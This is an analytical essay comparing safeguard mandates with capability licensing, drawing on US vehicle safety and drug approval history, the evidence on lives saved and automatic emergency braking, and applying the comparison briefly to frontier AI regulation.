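# Mandating proven safeguards or licensing new capabilities: two strategies for regulating dangerous technology, and their AI equivalents

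## What do the two strategies require, and of whom?

A safeguard mandate requires every covered product or firm to have a specified protective feature or practice, as seat belt rules do for cars. A capability licence forbids a new product, system or activity until an authority permits it, as drug laws do for medicines. In *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation*, Peter Huber (1983) called the first approach standard setting and the second screening, and argued that American law had come to apply lenient standard setting to old dangers and strict screening to new ones. Legislators now face a similar choice over artificial intelligence, where they can require particular protections of every developer or require permission for the most capable systems.

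### A braking rule and a drug law

In May 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, ordered that new cars and light trucks brake by themselves when a crash is imminent and the driver has not reacted. The rule, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), covers collisions with vehicles ahead and with pedestrians. Under *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, in the online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), a car may have to approach a stationary dummy vehicle at any speed from 10 to 80 km/h with nobody touching the brake, and it fails if it makes contact. Other tests use a pedestrian mannequin, in daylight and in darkness. Another checks that the car does not brake sharply when it drives over a steel plate of the kind that covers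 roadworks.

Rules of this type are performance standards, which set the result a safeguard must achieve in a test and leave the design to the maker. In November 2024, NHTSA answered carmakers' objections in a second document of the same title, pointing out that the rule does not specify when the brakes must engage or how hard. A carmaker may use cameras, radar or anything else, as long as the car stops before a collision.

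Under the U.S. Code's *New drugs* section, by contrast, nobody may put a new drug on the interstate market until an approval is in effect. The applicant must submit full reports of its safety and effectiveness studies, along with the drug's composition, manufacturing methods and proposed label. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), acting for the health secretary, must refuse approval if the tests do not show that the drug is safe, or if there is no "substantial evidence" that it has the effects claimed on its label. The statute defines that phrase as adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical ones, from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug works.

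Pre-market approval is one of several forms of capability licence. It requires an authority to review evidence on a product before anyone may sell it. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) identifies two components, compulsory testing and a regulator who can use the results to veto the next step. An authority could also grant licences on other grounds, such as a fee or a professional qualification.

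### When the rules act

Research on automatic braking goes back to the 1990s, and NHTSA began testing the systems in 2010. By 2024 most new cars already had some version. Regulators usually mandate a safeguard at this stage, when firms have already developed it and its use is spreading. The mandate changes coverage, the share of products in use that have the safeguard. The safeguard's effect also depends on its effectiveness, the percentage by which it reduces the target harm in products that have it.

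Multiplying a safeguard's effectiveness by its coverage gives a rough estimate of the harm avoided. If a braking system prevents 40 per cent of a certain type of crash in cars that have it, and a quarter of the cars on the road do, it prevents about 10 per cent of those crashes overall. This assumes that cars with and without it face similar traffic. Full coverage would raise the figure to 40 per cent. Coverage rises slowly, because a rule for new cars leaves the old ones on the road until their owners scrap them.

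The drug law applies much earlier. A company must send the FDA its laboratory data and its trial plan, then wait 30 days before testing the drug on people. The agency can halt a trial at any time if it finds an unreasonable risk to the participants. When the trials are over and the company applies to sell the drug, the statute gives the agency 180 days to approve it or offer a hearing, or longer if both sides agree. Until the drug is approved, hardly anyone outside the trials can take it, whatever its merits.

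### Who has to prove what

Under a mandate, a firm can carry on as before until the regulator has made the case for change. NHTSA has to show that a vehicle standard is practicable, meets a need for safety and is stated in objective terms, and a regulator that cannot support its standard risks losing in court. Under a licence, the firm has to make the case. The FDA can refuse a drug without showing that it harms anyone, because the drug statute lists insufficient information about safety as a separate ground for refusal.

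Huber recounts a dispute over benzene that shows how much the burden of proof matters. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets standards for American workplaces, no longer wanted to prove the danger of one chemical at a time. It planned to make employers prove that exposure was safe for any substance that caused cancer in animals, and its benzene standard followed the same thinking. In 1980 the Supreme Court rejected the standard, holding that OSHA itself had to demonstrate a significant risk because Congress had not made it a licensing agency.

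Whoever carries the burden of proof also pays for the information. Huber imagines a perfectly safe pesticide that would earn its maker $19 million but needs $20 million of tests for its licence. The maker never applies, so no regulator ever sees the product. Licensing also favours large products over small ones, because one broad-spectrum pesticide costs less to license than several narrow ones. Delay loses money for a licence applicant but saves money for a firm that expects a mandate, so that firm may hire lawyers to prolong it.

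Carpenter and Ezell describe the benefits of licensing. A regulator usually demands more evidence before launch than a firm would want for its own purposes, so firms run more tests. Drug companies also depend on a stream of future products, which gives even a profitable company a reason to behave well in front of the agency that will judge them. Huber's missing pesticide is a real loss, but some of the money spent on licensing produces knowledge that nobody would have paid for voluntarily.

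Once a mandate is in force, someone still has to check that products comply. The United States relies on self-certification for cars, in which the maker declares that its product meets the standard and the regulator checks afterwards. The U.S. Code's *Certification of compliance* section requires this declaration at delivery to the distributor or dealer. NHTSA's *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2025) adds that the agency does not approve vehicles in advance and that the law expects makers to use "reasonable care" when they certify. According to NHTSA's *OVSC Mission*, the agency's compliance office then buys cars from ordinary dealerships, to get what a customer would get, and sends them to independent laboratories for testing. A failed test leads to an investigation that can end in a recall.

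### What the regulator must know beforehand

Before mandating a safeguard, a regulator needs to know how many people the hazard hurts, which measure would protect them, how to test that measure repeatably and whether makers can afford it. For automatic braking, NHTSA could count nearly 2.2 million police-reported rear-end crashes involving light vehicles in 2019, with 1,798 deaths and 574,000 injuries. It also judged the technology mature enough to require. A safeguard is mature enough to mandate when researchers have measured its effect in real use and know its side effects, and several makers can supply it.

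Regulators sometimes go further and require more than products on sale can do, to push makers to improve them. This is called a technology-forcing rule, and NHTSA acknowledged that its braking rule is one. Carmakers had objected that no car in the agency's 2020 research met every requirement. They also objected that only one car in its later tests with a vehicle ahead avoided contact in every scenario, and that even this car did not do so on every run. The agency replied that the law lets it demand improvements, that this car sold for less than the market average and that other models were improving fast.

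On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031 because, according to *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". The same announcement described automatic braking as standard on almost all new light vehicles. These statements can both be true because braking at modest speeds in daylight is close to a mature safeguard, while avoiding every collision at high speed or in the dark is still a target. How mature a safeguard is therefore depends on the performance the rule requires, and a technology-forcing rule gives up some of the certainty that makes a mandate attractive.

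A licensing authority can begin with much less knowledge of the harm, since finding out is the applicant's job. But it needs a clear object to license and some way to see what applicants do. Carpenter and Ezell set out the conditions that make drug approval workable. A drug is an identifiable molecule with an identifiable sponsor, it is hard to run a trial in secret, and insurers and pharmacies make it hard to sell an unapproved medicine at scale. Toxicologists also know which harms to look for. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and there are established measurements and statistics for that risk. Without these conditions, a regulator could still refuse approval but would have little basis for its decision.

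### Familiar harms and new ones

Mandates suit common harms that already show up in statistics, while licences suit harms that nobody has yet been able to count. American law has broadly followed this division. Huber's examples from 1983 include standards for cars but licences for aircraft, and standards for coal smoke but licences for nuclear plants.

Huber doubted that differences in knowledge explain the pattern, because scientists were still arguing about hazards as old as asbestos and wood fires. He thought politics explained it better. Cleaning up an old hazard costs identifiable companies and customers money, whereas keeping a new product out seems to harm no one, because the people who would have benefited do not know what they missed. This gives old hazards some protection, and Huber concluded that heavy screening of new products can make life more dangerous overall. His conclusion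 assumes that new technologies are almost always safer than those they replace. The essay supports this with examples, such as plastic bottles replacing glass ones that exploded, but no systematic count. Licensing looks much better if even a few new products are far more dangerous than the ones they replace.

### Errors and delay

A licensing authority can wrongly approve a harmful product, or wrongly block or delay a good one. Demanding more evidence makes the first error rarer and the second more common, unless the tests become more accurate. The first error is also easier to notice. Doctors and courts can often identify people injured by an approved drug, but a patient who dies for lack of a drug still under review is seldom recorded as a victim of the review.

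Delay harms people when a beneficial product or safeguard arrives later than it could have. If a drug would prevent 1,000 deaths a year, two unnecessary years of review mean that 2,000 people die whom the drug would have saved. The same calculation applies when a rule requiring a proven safeguard comes two years late, which critics of licensing tend to overlook. NHTSA defended its braking rule by arguing that waiting for the market would mean deaths and injuries that a requirement could avoid. Mandates can also do harm by forcing a device with bad side effects into every product at once. The steel-plate test exists because a car that brakes hard for no reason is dangerous.

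### Mixed forms

Few real systems use only one of the two strategies. European car regulation has much the same aim as American regulation but controls sales differently. According to the European Transport Safety Council's *Comparative Overview EU-US Vehicle Standards*, an authority in the European Union must verify a vehicle's compliance before the maker may market it. This is a capability licence, since the car may not go on sale without permission. But its conditions are a list of known safeguards, so the authority need not judge whether the car is safe in general.

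Drug approval is a form of licensing that can also require safeguards. The Code of Federal Regulations' *21 CFR Part 314*, which holds the FDA's rules for new drugs, includes a form of accelerated approval for serious illnesses "with restrictions to assure safe use". The drug may be sold only with stated protections. The U.S. Code also requires the agency to withdraw approval if later experience shows the drug to be unsafe, and allows immediate suspension when the danger is imminent. A regulator that can attach safeguards to a licence can approve a product that it would otherwise refuse.

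Some statutes use both strategies on a single problem. The Clean Air Act, in Huber's account, sets standards for outdoor air quality and also screens major new sources of pollution before they start up. Combining the two costs more, because the regulator has to maintain the standards and staff the screening.

### Why the choice is disputed for AI

Much of the argument concerns frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. *Frontier AI Regulation*, an early proposal, combines safety standards with registration and reporting, and treats licensing as one way to enforce them. AI developers have no equivalent of the clinical trial, so a licence might instead depend on a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The government would need staff with the skill to judge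 it. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI with banking, where American agencies employed more than 60,000 examiners in 2022, and find no similar degree of oversight for AI developers.

Mandates need staff too. According to Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026), Congress ordered 22 rules from the agency between 2012 and 2015, and by 2022 it had finished six, all of them late. Its workforce has since fallen from 790 in 2024 to 554. Legislators also have limited political capital, and if they pass one AI law, they may not pass another for years. A law that covers only the licensing of frontier models leaves ordinary systems without required protections, while one that only mandates known safeguards may leave the regulator, like OSHA in 1980, with no power to make anyone wait when it suspects a hazard but cannot yet prove it.

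## How much harm have mandated vehicle safeguards prevented?

The first federal safety standards for American vehicles took effect in January 1968. Since 1975, NHTSA has used crash records to measure how each safeguard affects road deaths. Charles Kahane, a retired NHTSA analyst, combined these evaluations in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* and estimated that safety equipment in cars and light trucks saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012. Seat belts accounted for 329,715 of them. He also estimated that, given the same driver, roads and mileage, an occupant's risk of dying was 56 per cent lower in the average vehicle on the road in 2012 than in the average vehicle on the road in the late 1950s.

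These figures include the effects of equipment that carmakers fitted before any rule required it, so the law's share is smaller than the total. That share is also harder to estimate than the total, which itself depends on a model of what would have happened without the equipment.

### Counting people who did not die

Nobody can directly count the people saved by seat belts, so Kahane estimated the number from the people who died. NHTSA's evaluators had already estimated each device's effectiveness as a percentage, typically by comparing vehicles built just before a model received the device with those built just after, using statistical controls for other differences. Kahane applied these percentages to the federal record of fatal crashes.

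The paper illustrates the method with 1,000 unbelted drivers killed in frontal crashes with other vehicles, all in cars with 1960 equipment, which meant a rigid steering column and no air bag. Energy-absorbing steering columns, which give way when the driver hits them, would have cut the deaths by 12.1 per cent, to 879. Three-point belts would have cut the remaining deaths by 42 per cent, to 510, and air bags would have cut those by a further 25.3 per cent, to 381. Together the three devices would have saved 619 of the 1,000. Adding the percentages would give 794, which is too many because an air bag cannot save a driver whom the belt has already saved.

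With real data, the calculation runs in reverse. It might start with 381 recorded deaths of belted drivers in 1999 cars that had all three devices. Removing the air bag, the newest device, raises the count to 381 ÷ (1 − 0.253), or 510. Removing the belt raises it to 879, and replacing the steering column raises it to 1,000. In general, if *n* people died despite a device with effectiveness *e*, the estimated number it saved is *n* × *e* ÷ (1 − *e*). Kahane calls this inference "a leap of faith" because nobody can identify the people saved.

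The order in which the analysis removes devices affects how many lives it credits to each one, but not the total. Kahane estimates that seat belts saved 15,485 lives in 2012, while NHTSA's official figure is 12,174. The official figure is how many more people would have died if no one had worn a belt and cars were otherwise unchanged. Kahane first removes newer devices such as stability control, which leaves more potential deaths for belts to prevent.

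| Safeguard | Lives saved, 1960–2012 | Lives saved in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Seat belts | 329,715 | 15,485 |
| Energy-absorbing steering columns | 79,989 | 2,407 |
| Frontal air bags | 42,856 | 2,930 |
| Stronger door locks | 42,135 | 1,127 |
| Padded interiors and instrument panels | 34,477 | 1,350 |
| Side-impact protection | 32,288 | 1,512 |
| Child seats | 9,891 | 357 |
| Electronic stability control | 6,169 | 1,362 |
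| All safeguards, including smaller ones not listed | 613,501 | 27,621 |

Kahane left out devices for which NHTSA had found no significant reduction in deaths. The Regulatory Review's *Safety Standards Make an Impact* points out that these include antilock brakes, which prevented crashes and injuries but not deaths, and windshield glazing designed to prevent cuts.

### Why coverage and use matter as much as effectiveness

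The number of lives saved each year rose slowly through the 1970s, stood at 4,835 in 1984, and reached 11,292 by 1988. Belts did not improve in those four years, but New York's belt-use law, the first in the country, took effect in December 1984, and most other states soon passed their own.

Belts had been in cars for years by then, but few people wore them. Use rose from below 15 per cent in 1983 to above 80 per cent by 2007, according to *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS*, a NHTSA report on the federal vehicle safety standards (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024). A belt that cuts the risk of death by 42 per cent prevents about 6 per cent of deaths if 15 per cent of occupants wear it, and about 36 per cent if 86 per cent do, which was the rate in 2012. This calculation assumes that people who buckle up are as likely to crash as people who do not. For a safeguard that needs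 the user's cooperation, the earlier formula of effectiveness times coverage must therefore also be multiplied by the share of people who use it.

Belt-use laws raised belt use more when they let police stop a driver merely for not wearing a belt, which is called primary enforcement. Other laws allowed a fine only when police had stopped the driver for something else. Cohen and Einav's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* compared American states from 1983 to 1997 and found that laws with primary enforcement raised belt use by about 22 percentage points, while the others raised it by about 11.

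They also found that extra belt use saved fewer lives than the government expected. They estimated that raising use from 68 to 90 per cent would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, while the federal estimate was 5,536. One plausible reason is that cautious people, who crash less, comply first. This problem affects Kahane's method less than it affects a forecast, because the method starts from belted people who died.

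Stability control works without the driver's cooperation, braking individual wheels when the vehicle starts to skid. It saved 1,362 lives in 2012, when every new car and light truck had it but only 20 per cent of the cars and 22 per cent of the light trucks on the road did. At the same rate per equipped vehicle, it would have saved roughly 6,000 if every car and light truck on the road had been equipped. The true figure would be somewhat lower, since new vehicles cover more miles than old ones.

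### How much of the total belongs to the law

Kahane's total includes some equipment that owed little to federal rules. Carmakers strengthened their door locks in the 1960s and followed industry standards that NHTSA later adopted. They also added devices that no rule requires, such as pretensioners, which tighten a seat belt in a crash.

Simons and colleagues tried to separate the lives saved by federal standards from those saved by safety features that carmakers fitted voluntarily. They estimated that more than 860,000 lives were saved between 1968 and 2019, and credited 552,174 of them, or 64 per cent, to the standards. In its press release for the research, *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, NHTSA attributed all 860,000 to its standards.

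To split the total between the law and voluntary adoption, Simons and colleagues assumed that, without each rule, the share of new vehicles with the device would have stayed at its level in the last model year that began before NHTSA formally proposed the rule. If 30 per cent of new cars complied in that year, 50 per cent in the next and 100 per cent in the year after, the law gets credit for 20 percentage points in the second year and 70 in the third.

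Freezing the share of vehicles with a device at its level when a rule was proposed probably overstates the law's effect, because regulators tend to propose rules for devices that are already spreading. Carmakers fitted stability control to 16.8 per cent of light trucks in 2004 and 49.4 per cent in 2007. NHTSA proposed its rule in September 2006, so the method assumes that half of light trucks would never have had stability control without it. The standards' share of lives saved also includes people whom belts saved only because states passed laws on wearing them. Other errors may make the estimate too low. Carmakers may fit a device early because they expect a rule, which the method counts as voluntary, and NHTSA may have counted some early equipment that would have failed the final test. On balance, 552,174 lives saved looks high for the standards alone.

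Even so, the cost compares well with the benefit. Simons and colleagues estimate that the required equipment cost $586 billion over the 52 years, in 2019 dollars, including the fuel needed to carry its weight. That is about $1.1 million for each life they credit to the law, without counting the injuries and damage avoided. If the law saved only half as many lives, the cost would be about $2.1 million each, still well below the $11.3 million at which the researchers value preventing a death.

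Better vehicles also explain only part of the improvement on American roads. Deaths of vehicle occupants per mile travelled fell by 81 per cent between 1960 and 2012, according to *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015). If vehicles reduced the risk by 56 per cent, then everything else, including roads, medical care and changes in driving, must have reduced the remaining risk by about the same proportion. Between 1979 and 2002, total road deaths fell by 16.2 per cent in the United States and by 46 to 51 per cent in Britain, Canada and Australia, according to a book by the traffic safety researcher Leonard Evans, published by Science Serving Society. These figures are not adjusted for growth in traffic, but the gap is large given that the United States regulated its vehicles throughout the period.

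Carmakers also respond to publicity. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, crashes new cars and publishes ratings. Its paper *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety’s crashworthiness ratings program* estimates that improvements made in response to these tests saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024. To try to exclude the effect of federal rules, the institute counted only vehicles that already had side air bags and stability control after those rules appeared. The institute was assessing its own programme, but the estimate suggests that ratings can push carmakers beyond the legal minimum.

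All these totals depend on assumptions about what would have happened without the safeguards. Kahane's model assumes that Americans would have driven the same distances in the same way without safer cars, and that annual deaths would have climbed towards 61,000. Kahane accepts that the public might then have demanded stricter driver licensing or lower speed limits, which would have saved some of the same people. Different assumptions can change the total greatly. The epidemiologist Leon Robertson estimated that traffic safety measures of all kinds prevented about 5.8 million American deaths from 1968 to 2015 (Jensen, 2018, *Researcher says auto safety measures prevented millions of deaths*).

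### Do drivers cancel out the gains?

The best-known challenge to vehicle mandates came from the economist Sam Peltzman, who argued in 1975 that people in safer cars take more risks. Engineering studies, which assumed that driving would not change, implied that deaths would have been 20 per cent higher without the required devices. Peltzman compared actual deaths with a statistical estimate of deaths without regulation and found no overall reduction. He concluded that fewer car occupants had died, but that more pedestrians had died and there had been more non-fatal crashes.

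Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, set out the reasoning as a formula. A driver with income *Y* gets a benefit *V(s)* from driving at speed *s*, pays *p* for an air bag and may suffer an injury that costs *L*. The driver's expected welfare is then:

*Y* + *V(s)* − Pr(accident | air bag, *s*) × *L*(air bag, *s*) − *p*

An air bag reduces the expected harm from injuries at any given speed, which gives drivers less reason to slow down. A driver can take the whole gain as safety, use it all to drive faster, or do some of each. We need data to find out which happens, because the formula allows all three.

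Drivers would have to drive much more dangerously to cancel the gains completely. If a device cuts the risk of death in a crash by a fraction *e*, the number of equally severe crashes must rise by a fraction *e* ÷ (1 − *e*) to offset it. That means 25 per cent more crashes for a device that is 20 per cent effective, and 72 per cent more for a seat belt that is 42 per cent effective.

Most later researchers have found less offsetting behavior than Peltzman did, or none. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated his model on richer data and found little or no offsetting. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some offsetting, but much larger safety gains from the engineering.

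Belt-use laws offer a cleaner test, because states passed them in different years. If belts make drivers reckless, more pedestrians and cyclists should die after such a law, since a driver's belt doesn't protect them. Some earlier researchers had found more of these deaths where more people wore belts. Cohen and Einav argued that this finding confused cause and effect, since people are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous. When Cohen and Einav used only the differences in belt use that the laws produced, the link with deaths outside the car disappeared.

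Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the analysis with data up to 2019 and newer statistical methods. They found that primary enforcement reduced occupant deaths per mile by 5 to 9 per cent. The weaker laws had a smaller effect, which varied with the method. The main results showed no increase in deaths outside the car, although a few alternative versions did, mostly when they gave populous states more weight. Even with such an increase, the laws would probably still save lives overall. In Cohen and Einav's period about 35,000 occupants and 5,000 people outside cars died each year, so a 5 per cent fall in occupant deaths would save 1,750 lives and a 5 per cent rise in deaths outside cars would add 250 deaths.

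Winston and colleagues provide the main evidence for offsetting among individual drivers. They followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996, including 271 who switched to a car with an air bag and 270 who switched to one with antilock brakes. Careful drivers were more likely to buy these features, so a simple comparison would have overstated the devices' benefits. After adjusting for this, they found that neither device had a significant effect on collisions or injuries. They suggested that drivers had responded to the extra safety by driving faster.

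However, their sample included 614 accidents with only property damage and just 32 with a possible or definite injury, too few to detect the 20 per cent reduction in injuries that engineers expected. They also had no measurements of speed, so they could only infer faster driving from the missing benefit. They mention another possible explanation for antilock brakes, which is that drivers may not have used them properly.

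In the interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* (Peltzman and Strong), Peltzman called his original calculation "a primitive piece of work" that an undergraduate would have to redo, but maintained that some offsetting follows any regulation. Later evidence fits that modest claim much better than the claim that regulation saved nobody. Even partial offsetting would make Kahane's total too high, particularly where evaluators measured a device's effect only among people already in a crash, because that method cannot detect extra crashes caused by bolder driving.

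### The interlock and the twenty-year air bag

NHTSA recognised early on that seat belts don't protect people who don't wear them. In 1969 it began work on a rule for passive restraints, such as air bags or self-fastening belts, which protect people without their having to do anything. Meanwhile, it let carmakers choose to install an ignition interlock instead in cars built from August 1973. The interlock kept the engine from starting until the people in front had buckled up, and most carmakers chose it for their 1974 models.

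Drivers hated the seat-belt interlock, which could keep a car from starting because of a bag of groceries on the passenger seat. In October 1974 Congress prohibited NHTSA from requiring interlocks and limited belt warning buzzers to eight seconds. The interlock targeted belt use, the factor that later proved to matter most, but it burdened every owner on every trip. A decade later, states pursued the same aim with fines for not wearing belts, and those laws survived.

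In 1976 the transportation secretary, William Coleman, suspended the passive restraint rule because he feared another public revolt. His successor, Brock Adams, reinstated it in 1977, to be phased in starting with 1982 models. In 1981, under President Reagan, NHTSA revoked the rule, reasoning that it might achieve little because carmakers now planned to comply almost entirely with automatic belts, which owners could easily detach.

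Insurers sued, and the case reached the Supreme Court as *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The Court noted that the requirement had been "imposed, amended, rescinded, reimposed, and now rescinded again." It ruled unanimously that NHTSA had acted arbitrarily, because the agency had not considered requiring air bags alone, and doubts about detachable belts were no reason to abandon air bags. The Court held that an agency must justify withdrawing a safeguard mandate as well as imposing one.

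In 1984 the next transportation secretary, Elizabeth Dole, issued a new rule requiring carmakers to phase in automatic protection from the 1987 models, unless states with two-thirds of the population passed adequate belt-use laws by April 1989. This gave carmakers a reason to lobby for belt laws, so the fight over air bags contributed to the surge in belt use after 1984. Too few states met the conditions, so the requirement stood. In 1991 Congress required air bags specifically, in every new car from the 1998 model year.

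Kahane's figures can be used to estimate roughly how many lives are lost when a mandate is delayed. Delaying a requirement for new cars by a year also delays the device's spread through the fleet by a year, so the eventual loss is about one year of benefit at full coverage. Over 90 per cent of vehicles had frontal air bags in 2012, when the bags saved 2,930 lives by Kahane's method and 2,213 by NHTSA's official one. A ten-year delay would therefore have led to about 22,000 to 29,000 more deaths. The number could have been higher, because far fewer people wore belts in the 1970s and 1980s, or lower, because the air bags of that period would have been cruder.

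Early air bags endangered some of the people they were meant to protect. NHTSA's crash test required cars to protect an unbelted dummy the size of an average man at about 48 km/h, which encouraged carmakers to use bags that inflated forcefully. A child or small adult sitting close to one could die in a minor collision. Winston and colleagues cite a claim that air bags had killed more than 100 small adults and children. Kahane credits frontal air bags with saving far more people, 42,856, but the victims included children who would otherwise have walked away from the crash. NHTSA relaxed the test in 1997 to allow gentler bags, and later required designs that switch off or inflate softly when a child is in the seat. Kahane still advises that children aged 12 and under ride in the back. By the earlier definition, air bags were not yet a mature safeguard when Congress mandated them, because their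 side effects had not been measured at scale.

In *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), the legal scholars Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst drew on this history to argue that Congress had created NHTSA in 1966 to write forward-looking standards, but that by the mid-1970s the agency had largely turned to recalling defective cars. They put much of the blame on the courts. In 1972 an appeals court upheld the passive restraint rule in principle but sent it back because the specifications for the test dummy were too vague. In 1978 another court struck down central parts of a braking standard for heavy trucks, after the antilock systems that the standard had pushed onto the market proved unreliable. Judges were far more accommodating about recalls, where NHTSA only had to show that a part was failing in significant numbers. The same 1974 law that ended the interlock also made carmakers repair defects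 free of charge.

Recalls were also easier to defend politically, since the agency could blame a company for a specific fault without requiring anything of drivers. But defects cause only a small proportion of crashes, and many owners never take a recalled car in for repair. Mashaw and Harfst therefore doubted that recalls saved many lives and saw the agency's retreat from rule-making as a loss for safety.

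## What did the rule on automatic emergency braking add to a voluntary commitment?

Automatic emergency braking reached most new American cars before any law required it. In March 2016 NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) announced that 20 carmakers, which sold more than 99 per cent of US light vehicles, had promised to make it standard. Congress ordered a mandate in 2021 and NHTSA issued one in 2024. Its main deadline is almost three years away, and the agency now wants to move it to 2031. How much the rule adds to the pledge depends on how well today's automatic braking systems work.

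### What the carmakers promised

The 20 companies agreed to fit automatic braking to at least 95 per cent of their vehicles in two phases. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) gives the deadlines as 2023 for vehicles weighing up to 8,500 pounds fully loaded and 2026 for those up to 10,000 pounds, which added large pickups and vans. By NHTSA's count, about 90 per cent of new light vehicles built in 2022 had a system. Stellantis was the last company to finish, and IIHS announced on 2 December 2026 that all 20 had met the commitment.

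A modest system was enough to meet the voluntary commitment. The car had to slow by at least 10 mph in a test at either 12 or 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. A car that approached the target at 25 mph and hit it at 15 mph would pass. The pledge did not require cars to brake for pedestrians. Because the 95 per cent threshold applied to a company's whole output, a firm could also leave the system off more than 5 per cent of its heavy pickups, although Mercedes-Benz, Nissan and Stellantis equipped all of theirs.

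Safety ratings also encouraged carmakers to fit automatic braking, so the pledge was not solely responsible for its spread. NHTSA's consumer rating scheme, the New Car Assessment Program, listed collision warnings as a recommended technology from the 2011 model year and later added automatic braking. But adoption driven by ratings alone has tended to stall. NHTSA observed that stability control and rear-view systems reached only about 70 per cent of vehicles while they depended on the rating scheme.

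### How well the existing brakes work

The best evidence comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which NHTSA and 11 carmakers pool data. The non-profit research organisation MITRE runs it. Nine of the carmakers supplied lists of each car's factory-fitted features, and MITRE used vehicle identification numbers to match these to police crash reports from 16 states. MITRE's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* covered 98 million vehicles and 21.2 million crashes, and found that automatic emergency braking cut rear-end crashes by about half. The reduction was 46 per cent for models from 2015 to 2017 and 52 per cent for those from 2021 to 2023.

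In November 2025 PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) used the same data to separate crashes by severity.

| Crash type | Reduction in cars with the feature | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting the vehicle ahead, all crashes | 49.1% | 48.5 to 49.7% |
| Hitting the vehicle ahead, moderate injury or worse | 55.3% | 53.8 to 56.8% |
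| Hitting the vehicle ahead, serious injury or death | 41.8% | 36.2 to 46.9% |
| Hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, any injury | 8.5% | 3.6 to 13.2% |
| Hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, serious injury or death | 10.0% | 1.5 to 17.8% |

The researchers did not know how far each car had travelled, so they could not calculate crashes per mile. They used a method called quasi-induced exposure, which takes a second type of crash as a stand-in for distance. Automatic brakes should not affect how often another driver runs into the back of a car, but a car that spends more time in traffic will suffer more such collisions. Researchers can therefore compare how often cars hit the vehicle in front with how often someone hits them from behind:

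effectiveness = 1 − (*A* ÷ *B*) ÷ (*C* ÷ *D*)

Here *A* is the number of equipped cars that hit the vehicle ahead, and *B* is the number of equipped cars that another driver hit from behind. *C* and *D* are the same counts for cars without the feature. If *A* is 600, *B* is 1,200, and *C* and *D* are both 1,000, then *A/B* is 0.5 and *C/D* is 1, so the feature has halved the crashes. PARTS then used a regression to adjust for the driver's age, alcohol, weather, lighting, speed limits and other factors. It also corrected the results for models from 2020 onwards, because so few of them lacked the feature that its effect was hard to separate from general improvements in new cars.

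The estimates have several weaknesses, which do not all bias them in the same direction. One is that the data record whether a car left the factory with automatic braking but not whether the system was on at the time of the crash. Cars whose drivers had switched it off count as equipped, so the estimates understate the effect of a working system. They do measure the effect of fitting the system to cars with real drivers, which is closer to what a regulator needs to know.

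The method would overstate the benefit if automatic brakes stopped some cars so abruptly that other drivers ran into them. If being hit from behind became 5 per cent more common for equipped cars, the true reduction in front-to-rear crashes would be about 47 per cent instead of 49. PARTS cites earlier work, based on miles travelled, that supports its choice of comparison crash. The researchers also could not distinguish crashes that the brakes prevented from those they made less severe, and they relied on police officers' judgement of injuries.

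There were too few fatal crashes for a stable estimate of the effect on deaths alone. The lower figure for serious and fatal crashes may reflect high speeds and impaired drivers, which the systems were not designed to handle.

PARTS found that pedestrian braking is much less effective than earlier research had suggested. When NHTSA issued its rule, it cited an IIHS estimate that the technology prevents 25 to 27 per cent of pedestrian crashes, about twice the top of PARTS's range. Darkness may partly explain the low figure, since 77 per cent of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark. However, PARTS found no significant difference between lighting conditions, and had limited data to detect one.

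### What the standard demands

NHTSA's main argument for a rule was that the pledge covered speeds at which few people die. In 2019, only 1 per cent of fatal rear-end crashes by light vehicles happened on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, while 38 per cent happened where the limit was 65 mph or more. The rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 (FMVSS 127), is therefore more demanding than the pledge.

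| | 2016 pledge | FMVSS 127 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles covered | 95% of each company's output | All new light vehicles |
| Vehicle ahead | Lose 10 mph in a test at 12 or 25 mph, or 5 mph in both | No contact in tests at up to 62 mph |
| Highest speed at which the brakes must act | 25 mph (the faster test) | About 90 mph for a vehicle, 45 mph for a pedestrian |
| Pedestrians | Not covered | No contact in tests, in daylight and darkness |
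| Switching it off | No rule | No button that only turns off the system, with an exception for police vehicles |
| Enforcement | None in law | Recalls and penalties |

The car must stop for a stationary vehicle from speeds of up to 50 mph without any braking by the driver, though the tests at the highest speeds include some. A car's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so stopping from 50 mph removes more than six times as much energy as slowing from 25 to 15 mph.

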